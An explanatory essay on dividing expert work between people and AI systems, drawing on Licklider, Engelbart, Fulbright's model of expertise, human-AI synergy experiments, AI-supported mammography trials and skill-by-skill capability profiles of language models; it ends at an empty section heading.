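# Dividing cognitive skills between people and AI systems as capabilities grow

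## What it means to share expert thinking with a machine

An expert diagnosing a disease or planning a military campaign perceives the situation, recalls similar ones, analyses the options, judges between them and acts. For most of history, people did all of this themselves, with tools that at most stored information or did arithmetic. AI systems now do some of this thinking, at times better than the people they work with, so hospitals and firms must decide which parts to give them. Researchers study that decision under names such as human-AI collaboration and cognitive augmentation. They draw on the psychology of expertise, computer science and, in recent years, hundreds of experiments that compare people, AI systems and the two working together.

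Breast cancer screening is a good example of dividing expert work between people and AI. In traditional screening, two radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical images, read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, described in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, an AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious findings on the image. One radiologist then read the mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

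The software and the radiologists both perceived, since both examined the image. Both also recalled, in a loose sense: a radiologist draws on remembered cases, the software on statistical patterns from its training images. Judging is harder to assign, because the radiologists judged whether a woman might have cancer, but the software's score had already determined how many radiologists would look. Only the doctors acted, by calling women back for more tests.

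*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but chance could explain a gap of that size. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading is no worse on this measure, which is a weaker claim than the one in AusDoc's headline.

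### Where the idea of a shared system came from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that a person and a computer might think as one system, before any computer was capable of it. He started from a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, which showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable. He then saw the answer within a few seconds.

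Licklider concluded that machines should take over the searching, calculating and plotting. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, evaluate the results and handle the rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. His evidence was thin, since he observed only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate. But another of his observations deserves more attention than the 85%. He wrote that he had chosen problems, to an embarrassing extent, by whether the clerical work was feasible. If that is right, a machine that only does preparatory work still changes what people think about.

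Licklider did not expect the division of work between people and computers to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do much militarily significant thinking on their own by 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the symbiosis, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Even during those years, he expected the computer to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a clearly secondary role. The MASAI software does the same kind of work in a role that is less clearly secondary.

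Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* offered terms for describing who does what. Engelbart treated a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods as a single system. He called processes that happen wholly inside the person explicit-human, and those that run in a tool without human intervention explicit-artifact. Composite processes combine the two.

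Engelbart gives the example of writing a memo. The writer plans it, develops the content, composes the text, produces the copy and distributes it. If the memo is a paragraph long, the writer can do the first three steps mentally, and only producing and distributing the copy are composite, meaning that they combine human work with tools. A long memo needs notes and successive drafts, so every step becomes composite. The same person may therefore use a skill unaided on an easy task but need tools for it on a harder one. Engelbart added that somebody also has to call up these steps in the right order and supervise them. He called this the executive capability, and it is easy to leave out when listing the steps of a job.

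Engelbart held that every composite process ultimately breaks down into purely human and purely artifact processes. Anyone dividing work can apply this by specifying who or what does each step, as in "the software scores the image, and one doctor reads it if the score is below 10", rather than "the doctor and the software diagnose together". He also warned that changing a low-level step affects the higher-level ones. When he tied a pencil to a brick to demonstrate this, his writing was slower, larger and less precise. He argued that people who had only such pencils would have kept different records and developed less careful written argument. Similarly, an AI system that takes over one routine step may change how people do the steps around it.

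### When a pair counts as an expert

Neither Licklider nor Engelbart expected the machine to do much of the high-level thinking. Fulbright and Walters (2022) drop that restriction in *Synthetic Expertise*. They use the word "cog" for an artificial system that performs all or part of at least one cognitive skill, and they treat a person and a cog working on the same task as a single unit, here called the pair. A cog can be as simple as a phone's voice assistant. When somebody asks it for the time, it registers and interprets the words, looks up the time and speaks the answer, but the person still does most of the thinking. The pair has "synthetic expertise" once it performs at the level of an expert in the field, and it makes no difference to an outside observer which member performed which skill.

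What it means to share expert thinking with a machine depends on what expertise is. *The Expertise Level* (Fulbright, 2022) reviews the main answers. In the account of psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon, an expert recognises a very large number of relevant cues in a situation and retrieves from memory what to do about them, which is why experts respond to new cases quickly and usually well. Experts are commonly estimated to hold 50,000 or more pieces of knowledge, gathered over about 10,000 hours, though researchers dispute both figures. Fernand Gobet, also a psychologist, instead defines an expert as someone whose results are vastly better than most people's. Many people who are knowledgeable and capable in a field don't meet that standard.

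Gobet defines expertise by results, so a novice and a good enough system together count as expert, and so does a system on its own. But in Chase and Simon's account, expertise depends on learned cues, which a novice who relies on the system has not acquired. A pair that is expert by results may stop being expert when the system goes down, or when it fails on a case and the person lacks the knowledge to notice.

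Fulbright and Walters also write their condition as a formula. The pair's cognitive work, *W*\*, is the person's work plus the work of each cog, and the pair reaches synthetic expertise when *W*\* ≥ *W*<sub>expert</sub>, the work an expert would do. This formula fits poorly with a definition based on results, because a pair can do a great deal of cognitive work and still get the wrong answer. The sum also has no term for errors that arise when one member misleads the other. Measuring the results directly is safer.

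### Augmentation and synergy

Measuring results raises the question of what to compare them with, and two standards are in use. There is augmentation when the pair does better than the person alone. There is synergy when the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI system alone. (Engelbart used "synergism" in an older sense, for a whole whose effect exceeds the sum of its parts.)

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that shows how much the standards can diverge. The experiment had three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. The interface, participant pool and AI system's accuracy were the same for all three.

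| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair compared with person | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

People did better with the system's help than alone on both tasks (augmentation), and they gained more on the hotel reviews. The combination outperformed both people alone and the system alone (synergy) only on the bird task. On the hotel reviews, people would have done better to accept every answer the system gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the system, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

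Much of the enthusiasm about working with AI rests on comparing the pair with the person alone, which is easier to beat than the better of the two. Fulbright and Walters, for instance, calculate the benefit of a cog as the pair's improvement over the person, divided by the person's performance. For the hotel reviews, that formula gives a gain of about 25% but doesn't show that the person was making the system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern when they pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, pairs did better than people alone, but in the experiments that also tested the AI system alone, the pair on average did worse than the better of its two members.

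Augmentation can still be the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the work to the machine. The relevant comparison is then with the person working unaided. MASAI meets that standard, but it cannot show whether there was synergy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

### Can, should and does

Many arguments about dividing work with AI confuse three questions: who can perform a skill, who should perform it, and who performs it now. Measuring how well people and AI systems perform the skill answers the first. The second also depends on how much harm errors cause, who is responsible for them, and which abilities people need to keep. Answering the third requires observing how the work is currently done.

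Mammography again shows the difference. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Berlin company Vara obtained European clearance in September 2026 for an AI system that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads all the others. The company estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026), so the system could in principle take over a large share of the reading. But most European programmes have two people read each image, and a certificate does not by itself change that. The certificate also does not settle whether a programme should use the system, and neither do the MASAI results, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram in that trial.

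An AI system can outperform experts without much improving their work when they use it. Fulbright and Walters discuss a system that detected 95.0% of melanomas where a group of 58 dermatologists detected 86.6%, and they take the gap as a sign that dermatologists would improve by working with it. Perhaps they would, but the gap alone does not show it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance, while the model alone scored 92%.

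That trial also shows that an older assumption is out of date. Fulbright and Walters expected cogs to do the simpler work for the immediate future while people did the higher-order work, and they considered understanding and evaluating beyond the technology of the day. But ranking competing diagnoses is evaluation, and GPT-4 was already good at it on written cases. Licklider's division of work had the same weakness, because he based it largely on what the machines of 1960 could not do. Such a division loses its justification when machines improve. For example, if a radiologist has the last word because the software misses too many cancers, better software removes that reason, but it doesn't affect the separate reason that a patient is owed a person who answers for the decision. It helps to write down which kind of reason applies to each skill.

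*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists further points to settle before people and AI systems do research together. Among them are which member has information the other lacks, when each should reach a judgement before hearing the other's, and what happens when they disagree. These only make sense once the work is in pieces, which suggests an order for the whole job:

1. List the skills the work needs and the knowledge each one draws on.
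2. Measure what the AI system can do, skill by skill. Learning new tasks, strategic planning and common-sense knowledge need a closer look, since Fulbright and Walters named all three as open research problems and much of the higher-order work depends on them.
3. Choose who does each skill, and note the reason.
4. Test the pair against the person alone and against the AI system alone.
5. Decide which skills people should go on practising even where the machine does them better.
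6. Measure and choose again when the system changes.

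## Listing the skills that a piece of expert work needs

To divide a piece of expert work, people first need a list of what it consists of. A job description lists duties, such as "reviews supplier contracts", but not the thinking they require. Fulbright's Model of Expertise is a general list meant to apply to both people and machines. It contains twelve skills that an expert performs and fourteen knowledge stores that those skills draw on.

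### The Model of Expertise

Half of the skills come from Bloom's taxonomy, a list of six thinking processes that educators published in the 1950s to help design courses and exams, and later revised. The processes range from remembering, the simplest, to creating, the most complex. A student who can do all six in a subject is considered to have mastered it, and Fulbright reasons that an expert must have mastered the subject too. Most of the other skills come from research on intelligent agents (systems that sense their surroundings and act on them to reach goals) and from work by Simon, Gobet and the AI researcher Luc Steels on what experts know.

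| Skill | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Storing and retrieving knowledge | Bloom |
| Understand | Classifying, identifying, explaining | Bloom |
| Apply | Using knowledge, solving | Bloom |
| Analyse | Comparing, contrasting, experimenting | Bloom |
| Evaluate | Judging, valuing, criticising | Bloom |
| Create | Designing, constructing, synthesising | Bloom |
| Perceive | Sensing and interpreting the surroundings | Agent theory |
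| Act | Doing something that changes the surroundings | Agent theory |
| Alter | Changing one's own goals | Agent theory |
| Learn | Changing what one knows | Agent theory and cognitive science |
| Extract | Matching a situation to deep knowledge of the field and retrieving what is relevant | Simon, Steels and Gobet |
| Teach | Passing knowledge and skills to others | Fulbright's own addition |

An expert who works with somebody or something else also needs a thirteenth skill, collaborating.

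Four of the knowledge stores hold general knowledge, knowledge of the field, common sense and memories of past experiences. Six more hold general and field-specific versions of three things: models for recognising situations, knowledge of how to carry out tasks, and methods for solving problems. An expert plumber, for example, has a model of how a leaky tap looks and sounds, and knows how to remove one. The last four stores hold the expert's goals, the current weight of each goal (its "utility value"), the actions the expert can take, and the states of the world the expert can tell apart. The weights change as work goes on. For a robot, recharging its battery matters little at the start of a journey, but more than anything else when the battery is nearly flat.

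The list should include the stores as well as the skills, because the same skill can need quite different knowledge. For example, recalling the legal notice period for ending a contract takes knowledge of the field, while recalling how a supplier behaved in the last dispute takes memories of past cases. An AI system with every statute but none of the firm's old correspondence can do only the first. Fulbright makes a similar point about AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a world champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo has useful strategies but no memories of learning them, whereas a human player can describe the game that taught them a strategy, including when it took place, who the opponent was and how they felt.

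Actions and perceivable states are worth listing alongside the stores, even though they are not knowledge in the usual sense. Whether an AI system can open the annexes to a contract or email the other side often matters as much as how well it reasons.

### What the Expertise Level adds to the Knowledge Level

Fulbright describes the skills as forming an "Expertise Level" on top of a scheme by the AI pioneer Allen Newell. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as circuits, logic and programs, and can work at one while ignoring the details of those below. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed another level above programs. At this level, a system is an agent with a body, goals and a set of actions, and its behaviour follows one principle: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. People reason this way about each other. If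 a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, we expect her to turn up, and we don't need to know how her memory works.

The Knowledge Level, however, is too coarse for dividing work. At that level, a doctor and an AI system that pool their knowledge would look like one agent that knows more. Newell's principle connects knowledge to action without specifying any mechanism in between, so there are no intermediate steps to assign to the doctor or the AI system. Skills are names for those steps, and the same names apply whether a brain or a program carries out the steps.

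The Expertise Level is not a level in Newell's strict sense, though. Newell insisted that levels are more than a convenient point of view, and he required each one to have a medium, components, rules for assembling the components, and laws that determine how the resulting system behaves. Fulbright names skills as the medium and notes that they combine into larger activities, but gives no rule for combining them and no law for predicting what an expert who has them will do. Newell's own Knowledge Level also stretched the requirements, since he admitted that it has no rules of assembly and is only an approximation, but it does yield predictions, as with the friend at the restaurant. The twelve skills are better treated as a checklist. We can use it to check whether the person or the AI system is responsible for evaluating, but not to predict how well they will do it.

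### Asking a phone for the time

Fulbright and Walters use the model to name the skill behind each step when someone asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the time. The person acts by asking. Siri perceives the words, analyses them to understand the request (though Fulbright and Walters concede that this understanding is rudimentary), recalls the time from the phone's clock, formulates a reply and acts by speaking it.

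Even here the assignments are debatable. Fulbright and Walters assign no skill to formulating the reply. By the model's definitions it would be creating, the highest skill in Bloom's order, although the software may only be inserting a number into a fixed sentence. Getting the time from a clock could as easily be perceiving as recalling. The account also omits the person's own steps of realising that they need the time, hearing the answer and using it.

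A larger difficulty is deciding where the task begins and ends. Siri performs all but one of the steps that Fulbright and Walters list. Yet they conclude that the person does most of the thinking, because the person asks the question in the middle of another task and performs most of the skills that task needs. Both counts are correct, since Siri does nearly all the work of finding out the time but very little of the work of cooking a dinner that has to be ready by eight. A claim that an AI system "does 80% of the work" is ambiguous in the same way unless it comes with a definition of the work.

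### A contract review, step by step

Suppose a company wants to buy software, and its lawyer reviews the supplier's draft contract with help from a language model that can search the company's files. The table below shows one way to divide that work, though not necessarily the best one.

| Step | Skill | Knowledge it draws on | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the company most needs from the deal | Evaluate | Goals, utility values | Lawyer |
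| Brief the AI system and question its answers | Collaborate | Goals, knowledge of the field | Both |
| Read the draft and its annexes | Perceive | Perceivable states (which files the system can open) | AI system |
| Label each clause by type, such as liability or termination | Understand | Models specific to the field | AI system |
| Find the company's standard wording | Recall | Knowledge of the field | AI system |
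| Notice that a clause resembles one that caused trouble before | Extract | Memories of past cases | Both |
| List where the draft departs from the standard wording | Analyse | Problem-solving methods specific to the field | AI system |
| Work out what the cap on liability would mean if the software failed for a week | Apply | Knowledge of the field, common sense | Both |
| Judge which departures matter | Evaluate | Utility values, memories of past cases | Lawyer |
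| Write replacement clauses | Create | Task knowledge specific to the field | AI system drafts, lawyer edits |
| Give up a demand to save the delivery date | Alter | Goals, utility values | Lawyer |
| Send the changes to the supplier | Act | Available actions (who may write to the supplier) | Lawyer |
| Explain the final terms to the manager who will run the contract | Teach | Knowledge of the field, common sense | Lawyer |
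| Record the concessions for next time | Learn | Memories of past cases | AI system |

A lawyer describing this job would probably mention reading, comparing and redrafting. Deciding what the company needs, briefing the software and recording the concessions are easier to forget, and steps that nobody is responsible for tend not to get done. The main benefit of going through all thirteen skills is that it helps catch these steps, even when some of the skills turn out not to apply.

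"Evaluate" appears twice because deciding what the company needs and judging the supplier's clauses are different tasks. A language model might be good at the second once somebody has told it the answer to the first, and a single line for "evaluation" would hide that possibility. The knowledge column matters too. If the company settled its last dispute with this supplier over the phone and nobody recorded it, the AI system can't connect the supplier's clauses to that dispute, however good it is at matching clauses.

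### Two other lists

Fulbright's list is not the only one available. An older and much shorter one comes from research on automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the functions that a system can automate into four classes:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. deciding and selecting an action
4. carrying the action out

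A designer can automate each of these to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper's aim was to provide an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and its main criterion was how the automation affects the performance of the people who work with it.

Four stages are quick to apply and suit work that repeats the same cycle many times a day, such as screening images or monitoring a power plant. They also make hidden decisions easy to spot. In the MASAI breast screening trial, the cycle runs twice, once for the software and once for the radiologists. Listing only the radiologists' cycle would leave out the software's part in deciding how many radiologists read each image.

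But the four stages have no obvious place for learning, teaching, creating or changing goals, which make up much of what separates an expert from an operator. The stages also rest on a picture of how people process information, and Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models of this type may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. They say this leads to a "frustrating discrepancy" between what the models predict and what happens in practice. This criticism is about the models' predictions, so it matters less if the stages are used simply to sort steps.

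The third list goes in the opposite direction. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, draw 18 basic capabilities from psychology and cognitive science. Fifteen of them fall into four families:

- **Memory:** remembering events, facts, learned procedures and one's own intentions.
- **Executive control:** working memory, attention and inhibition, cognitive flexibility, and planning.
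- **Objects and space:** recognising patterns, seeing what things can be used for, spatial reasoning, and knowing that things persist when out of sight.
- **Social and communicative:** reasoning about what others believe and want, empathy, and language.

The remaining three, imagining possible futures, assessing one's own thinking, and reasoning about causes, serve all four families.

Most of these skills would look odd in a job advertisement, such as knowing that a pallet still exists when another pallet is in front of it. Prunty and colleagues include them deliberately. Standard catalogues of occupational skills concentrate on what distinguishes one adult from another and leave out what nearly all adults can do. It isn't safe to assume that an AI system has these basic skills, because a system that is excellent at law may be poor at something a child can do.

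The choice of list therefore depends on the decision being made. Fulbright's skills are the best starting point for expert work that people and AI systems will share, because they cover goals, learning and collaboration and resemble the words experts use to describe their own work. The four stages are enough for a routine cycle with one decision at the end. The 18 capabilities are most useful after the steps are written down, for identifying what a step requires but doesn't mention and checking whether a particular AI system has it. They don't distinguish jobs well. When Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which capabilities their work activities needed most, planning, language and several kinds of memory received the most weight in nearly every activity, from checking products to managing people.

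### How a list can mislead

Fulbright's own work gives a reason to doubt what all three lists suggest, that a complex activity breaks down into parts in one correct way. The model includes composite skills built from the fundamental ones. Justifying a decision, for example, combines recalling, analysing and understanding. Predicting is also composite, but two papers break it down differently. Both include applying and evaluating, but Fulbright's paper adds recalling and analysing, while the paper by Fulbright and Walters adds understanding and creating. Neither paper explains its choice.

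An AI system that cannot create can still predict under the first recipe, but not under the second. I think both recipes describe sensible methods.

To predict whether a supplier will sue, a lawyer could look up its past disputes and compare them with this one, which takes recalling and analysing. The lawyer could instead imagine how the dispute would unfold, which takes creating. So a breakdown into skills describes one method of reaching a result, and other methods may reach it too.

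An AI system may use a method that no person would. Prunty and colleagues note that in programming, people rely heavily on planning and on memory for procedures, while AI systems often succeed by statistical pattern matching. A list of the skills a person needs for a piece of work can therefore be wrong about what an AI system needs. Prunty and colleagues conclude that only comparison with results from real use can show where the list is wrong. Until that comparison is made, it is safer to write down the result each step must produce and to treat the skill listed beside it as a description of how people usually produce that result.

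"Understand" poses a different problem, because nobody can observe understanding apart from its results. In the model, it means classifying, identifying and explaining. By that definition, a chess program that recognises that its king is in check understands something about chess. Fulbright writes that few people would agree that such programs understand the games they play, yet counts detecting a pattern in a medical image as partly understanding. The word is used here to mean both sorting things correctly and grasping what they mean, and only the first is easy to check.

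A list can avoid the problem by replacing the word with abilities that a colleague could test. For the contract, one test is whether the AI system labels the clauses correctly. A harder test is whether it can say what a clause would require in a situation the contract doesn't mention, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Whatever one thinks about machine understanding, a system that passes only the first test shouldn't have sole charge of any step that requires the second ability.

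"Evaluate" needs similar care. Fulbright says that chess and Go programs do some form of evaluating, whereas Fulbright and Walters say that the systems of their day could not evaluate. The two statements are compatible if scoring a board position is a much narrower job than judging a treatment or a contract. Each skill on a list should therefore state what it applies to, as in "evaluate which departures matter to this company".

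Skills also overlap. Fulbright uses five skills to describe how an AI system finds cancer in an X-ray image: perceiving, understanding, matching, analysing and evaluating. If the system is a neural network, these may be five names for a single computation that turns an image into a score. A hospital can decide what goes into the system and what happens to the score, but it can't separate out the analysing and give it to a radiologist.

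In people, too, perceiving is hard to separate from judging. Fulbright cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose experiments established how much perception matters to expertise. Experts see the most important features of a situation sooner than novices do. Deciding what is important is a judgement, so software that marks the suspicious areas of an image or the risky clauses of a contract takes over part of that judgement, even if "perceive" is the only skill assigned to it in the list.

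Measurements also show that capabilities overlap. Prunty and colleagues had two AI models rate some 19,500 test questions on how much they demanded each of 18 capabilities. The models' ratings hardly agreed for two of these, attention and remembering one's own intentions, and the researchers dropped both. They then merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that demanded one capability in a group usually demanded the rest. One group contained working memory, cognitive flexibility, pattern recognition and assessing one's own thinking. The researchers point out that this doesn't mean the four are the same, and different questions might have produced different groups. But listing two skills separately is of little use if every task in the job that needs one also needs the other.

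Finally, experts leave some skills out. The employees in the survey seldom chose spatial reasoning, knowing that things persist, or assessing one's own thinking. Prunty and colleagues suspect that these capabilities are harder to notice in oneself, and the limit of five choices per activity probably contributed. Experts are still the right people to ask, since they know their work better than they know any AI system. Watching them work and reviewing cases that went wrong also helps, because those cases are more likely to reveal a skill that everyone took for granted.

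### When a list is fine-grained enough

A workable test for each line of the list is to ask who does it and how a colleague would tell whether the result is good. If either answer is "it depends" or names two different things, the line needs splitting. If splitting it would change neither answer, it is specific enough.

Four lines of the contract table fail on the first question. "Notice that a clause resembles one that caused trouble before" splits into searching old contracts, which the AI system does, and remembering disputes that were never recorded in the files, which only the lawyer can do. Working out the effect of the liability cap splits into calculating the most the supplier would pay (AI system) and estimating what a week without the software would cost the company (lawyer). Writing replacement clauses splits into creating a draft and evaluating it. Collaborating splits into the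 lawyer's briefing and the AI system's report of anything it could not open or read.

"List where the draft departs from the standard wording" has a single owner, so it passes the first question, but it may fail the second. A colleague can check altered clauses by reading the two texts side by side, but checking for clauses the supplier has left out requires a separate pass through the full standard contract. An AI system could be reliable at finding one kind of change and not the other, so these should be two lines. Splitting the work further into "read the first clause" and "read the matching clause" wouldn't help, since the same system does both and nobody would check them separately.

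Splitting the work adds to it, because every change of owner creates a hand-off. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do and can impose new coordination demands. If the AI system calculates the payout and the lawyer estimates the loss, somebody must also check that both assumed the same week-long failure, so that check belongs on the list with its own owner.

Two people who know the job can test whether the list is clearly worded by applying it separately to the same past case. If they assign a step to different skills or expect different results from it, that line of the list is too vague to measure an AI system against.

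## Measuring what an AI system can do, skill by skill

AI developers usually report a system's ability as its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Suppose a language model scores 85% on MMLU, a test covering subjects from chemistry to law. A firm still can't tell which steps of a contract review to give the model, because the score doesn't show what the wrong answers had in common. The model may have lacked rare facts, lost track of long arguments or misjudged what people in a story believed, and each weakness would suggest a different division of work between the model and the firm's staff.

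Prunty and colleagues compare such a score to a high jumper's record of clearing 85% of her attempts. The record can't be used to predict her next jump without the heights of the bars, so it is far more useful to know that she can clear two metres. They also argue that it is more important for failures to be predictable than rare. If a model mostly goes wrong on clauses that refer to another document, a lawyer can handle those clauses and leave the rest to the model. If it makes fewer mistakes but they could be anywhere, someone has to check all of its work.

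Benchmark scores can also be wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in the answer key. On a software-repair benchmark, models could often name the faulty file from the bug report alone. They did so far less often on other software projects, which suggests that they had memorised the benchmark's code.

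### An uneven set of abilities

Researchers call the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because they are uneven, and a system can lack basic skills that nearly all adults have. This makes an average an unreliable guide to what a system can do.

Margondai and colleagues give examples of both strong and weak AI performance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts with PhDs in the field scored 65% and the best AI system scored 39%. Within about a year, the best systems had overtaken the experts. But robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 review. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, 62% of human attempts succeeded, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025.

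Gaps between people and AI systems can close quickly. On GAIA, a 2023 test whose questions are simple for people but take several steps, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-in tools scored 15%. AI systems have scored much higher since. Prunty and colleagues measure each ability separately, using a method that anyone can repeat when a new system comes out.

### Rating the questions

Their method starts by rating how much each test question demands of each capability. They took questions from 22 existing benchmarks on subjects such as planning, medical knowledge and social norms. For each of their 18 basic capabilities, they wrote a rubric describing six levels of demand, from 0 (the question doesn't need this capability) to 5 (only a small minority of people could meet the demand). In the rubric for reasoning about other people's minds, solving a Sudoku alone is at level 0, and working out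 that somebody hitting a coconut with a rock wants the food inside is at level 1.

The idea of rating questions this way comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues later published in *Nature*. Their collection contains 16,108 questions, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether an AI system would answer a new question correctly, and the predictions also worked for kinds of task and benchmarks they had held back. This is the best evidence so far that demand ratings measure something real, but it comes from test questions, not jobs.

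Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated the 19,535 questions, and Prunty and colleagues averaged their ratings. For the 16 capabilities they kept, the correlation between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 (imagining possible futures) to 0.81 (reasoning about other minds). The models were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions for every capability. But the great majority of the final ratings above zero were 1 or 2, and raters who use so little of a scale will often be within one level of each other by chance.

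Using language models to rate the questions that test language models is also somewhat circular, and Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the systems tested. Prunty and colleagues reply that applying a rubric is a different task from answering the question, and that the rubrics contain human judgement. They rely on earlier studies for the claim that language models apply rubrics much as experts do. A firm that wants to use the method could have its own staff rate a few hundred questions and compare their ratings with the models' ratings.

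### From right and wrong answers to a level

The next step is to estimate a system's level on each of the eight merged groups of capabilities, which Prunty and colleagues call dimensions. They write the level as *c* and put it on the same scale as the demand, *D*. The difference between them is the margin:

*m* = *c* − *D*

A system with a planning level of 4.25 has a margin of 2.25 on a question with a planning demand of 2, so it has ability to spare. A negative margin means the question requires more ability than the system has. The calculation leaves out dimensions that a question doesn't need. The scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies both the difficulty of a question and the ability needed for it by about 2.7.

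Most questions demand several abilities at once, so the method needs a rule for combining the margins. Averaging them assumes that a strength can make up for a weakness. Taking the lowest assumes that the weakest ability decides the result. Prunty and colleagues use a formula that falls between the two:

combined margin = −ln(average of *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>)

Suppose a question demands level 2 in both planning and object permanence (knowing that things continue to exist when out of sight), and a system is at 4.25 in planning but only 0.27 in object permanence. Its margins are 2.25 and −1.73. Their average is 0.26, but the formula gives −1.06, which is closer to the lower margin. The model then adds a constant and converts the result into a probability with an S-shaped curve. If the constant were zero, the predicted chance of a correct answer would be 26%, compared with 56% if the model averaged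 the margins.

The researchers work backwards from the system's right and wrong answers to estimate its level on each dimension. They start with the same broad guess for every dimension and use Bayesian statistics to find the levels that best explain the results. For example, a system that fails questions involving hidden objects but passes otherwise similar ones without them will get a low estimate for object permanence. The method gives a best estimate and a range for each dimension.

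To check the procedure, Prunty and colleagues simulated answers from 20 invented systems with known levels, then tried to recover those levels from the answers. The correlation between the true and recovered levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across dimensions. But the simulated answers came from the same formulas that the procedure uses, so the check shows that the procedure works if the formulas are right. It can't show whether real AI systems follow them.

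### What the profiles look like

The six systems tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. Several are small, cheap models, and stronger systems than any of the six now exist.

| Dimension | What it includes | Average of the six | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | Facts and information | 5.59 | 6.25 |
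| Social cognition | Others' beliefs, wishes and feelings | 4.08 | 4.79 |
| Language | Communicating in words | 4.02 | 5.03 |
| Information integration and control | Working memory, flexibility, pattern recognition, assessing one's own thinking | 3.70 | 4.90 |
| Episodic memory | Previous events | 3.23 | 2.67 |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning, learned procedures, imagining futures, spatial reasoning | 1.99 | 4.25 |
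| Instrumental reasoning | Causes, and what things can be used for | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| Object permanence | Things and people that are out of sight | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Ordinary scores would have hidden most of this. The six systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that needed semantic memory and 57.3% of those that needed action planning. These percentages are close because nearly every question needed both abilities. The researchers could separate the two abilities only by looking at how much of each a question demanded.

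The systems differed widely in planning, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.03 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25, with the next-best system at 2.37. Semantic memory varied much less, with five of the six systems scoring between 5.7 and 6.3. The better systems were ahead mainly in planning and combining information, so the planning average of 1.99 will probably be the first number in the table to go out of date. That figure also averages four capabilities, including spatial reasoning, so it doesn't measure planning alone.

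Some of the estimates are hard to take at face value. The highest level for object permanence, 1.58, belongs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the lowest overall accuracy of the six. It may be better at object permanence, or the formulas may be assigning its failures to the wrong dimensions. The 5.59 for semantic memory is higher than anything the questions tested, since few of them reached a demand of 4 on any dimension and none reached 5. It shows that these systems had more than enough factual knowledge for the test, but not how much more.

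The questions were also nearly all in text, and the systems answered without the tools and external memory that companies often add. Prunty and colleagues note that a program tracking what is happening in the background could in effect supply the missing object permanence. A firm that plans to use such additions should test the whole set-up, because the bare model's profile may understate what the full system can do.

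Finally, the levels depend on which systems are included. The model uses the same constant for all six, and adding or removing a system can shift every level. A firm can't compare a 4.25 from this study with a 4.25 from a separate study next year unless it runs the calculation on the old and new systems together.

### What the work needs

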